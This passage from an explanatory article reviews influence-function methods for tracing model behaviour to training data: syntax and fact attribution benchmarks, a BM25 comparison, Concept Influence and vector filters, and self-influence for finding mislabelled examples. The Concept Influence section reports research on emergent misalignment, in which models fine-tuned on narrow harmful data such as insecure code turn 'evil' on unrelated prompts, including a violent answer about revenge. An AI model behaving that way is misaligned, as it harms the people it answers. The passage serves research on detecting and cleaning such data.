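| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Test items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
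|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best method reached 35% on the openly licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia. Removing the supporting sentences also had less effect for facts. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got 20.5% right and the filtered model 17.3%, which left 261 facts to test.

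Sindlinger and colleagues compared these results with BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with a query. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on the rest. The reflexives score overstates how well BM25 works, because the filter for reflexives also matched words. Its poor score on facts understates it. The correct and incorrect sentences share one entity, which cancels in the comparison, so BM25 effectively searches only for the other. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. They also cite earlier work in which BM25 beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact.

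Many of the "misses" were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

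These precision figures don't measure how well the methods predict the effect of removing a sentence. A model's ability to use reflexives can depend on thousands of sentences together even if removing any one of them has almost no effect. A sentence outside the removed set may then have a larger marginal effect than any sentence inside it, so even an exact leave-one-out ranking could have low precision. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without the whole set but not without the top-ranked sentences, so we can't tell from their results how much of the low precision comes from errors in the scores and how much from the difference between the marginal effects of single sentences and the joint effect of the set.

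The exact percentages are also uncertain. Each model was trained with one seed, and in a hand-checked sample the filter for wh-islands caught only 62% of the relevant sentences. Adjusting the models' answers for sentence length changed which test items qualified. K-FAC's result for reflexives then rose from 30% to 46%, while its result for negative polarity items fell from 51% to 28%, with only eight items left.

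### Attributing a concept instead of a sentence

Part of the problem may be the choice of output. The loss on one test sentence depends on its topic, wording and length as well as on the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace this loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent a trait such as "evil" by a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, and compute

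$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $a(x_{\text{test}})$ is the activation vector for a test prompt and $z$ is a training example. This is an ordinary influence function with a different output.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They used four datasets, each half benign and half harmful, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, and fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. Another language model rated the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the rating substantially on every dataset, and they report that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence throughout. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples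 could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10.

The choice of output strongly affects the scores. On three of the four datasets, scores from ordinary influence and Concept Influence had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, even though both methods used the same model and an inverse Hessian. In one test, the fine-tuned model gave a violent answer to a prompt about getting revenge, and the answer also mentioned privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence gave higher scores to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave higher scores to data about criminality and conspiracy theories.

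Kowal and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, the vector filter, which scores a training example by how strongly it activates the concept in the original model. It needs no gradients and took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while ordinary influence took 1,161 seconds, not counting the inverse Hessian. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked unlike the behaviour being tested, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems. But it gave the best results on OASST1, a real collection of conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning the related model Qwen2-7B on all of OASST1 raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also gave a score of 67, but with an "evil" rating of 0.8.

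The vector filter succeeds on OASST1 even though it doesn't estimate what would happen without an example. A ranking can therefore be useful for cleaning data without predicting a counterfactual, so successful cleaning is weak evidence that influence scores predict one.

### Finding wrong labels

Finding wrong labels is probably the best case of scores being useful without being exact. The usual score is self-influence, the predicted change in an example's loss when that example is removed from training. *f-INE* (2025) explains that this works because a mislabelled example pulls the model towards its wrong label and the other examples give that label little support, so removing the example sharply raises its loss.

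In the regression, the predicted rises in squared error are 0.06, 0.94 and 1.48, and the actual rises are 0.07, 1.59 and 7.85. The last prediction is far too small, but someone who checks the points in order of score still starts with the third, whose target of 6 is twice what the other two points imply. Sorting by the size of the residual would put the second point first, because the third has pulled the line towards itself. Self-influence also takes leverage into account, which corrects the order here. If a person checks each label before changing it, a mistake in the ranking only wastes some of the reviewer's time.

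*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that the method found over 90% of the mislabelled digits in MNIST with less than 1% false positives. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled images. The paper suggests limited training data, a complex model and a Hessian restricted to the last layer as likely reasons.

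More faithful estimates of retraining aren't necessarily better for finding wrong labels. On MNIST with 20% of the labels changed at random, *f-INE* tested its own method, which accounts for randomness in training. The method found wrong labels 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK, which combines compressed gradients from several trained networks. It was 0.05% better than TracIn, which only adds up each example's estimated effects on the loss during training.

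Self-influence is less useful for other kinds of bad data. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) compared several influence-based scores on images and tables. Self-influence was effective at finding mislabelled examples, but none of the scores could find anomalous ones. A likely reason is that a flexible model can fit an unusual but correctly labelled input almost perfectly, which leaves a small residual and therefore a small score. Some of the scores also add up an example's positive and negative effects, which Myrtakis found can cancel, giving an example with large effects a score of zero.
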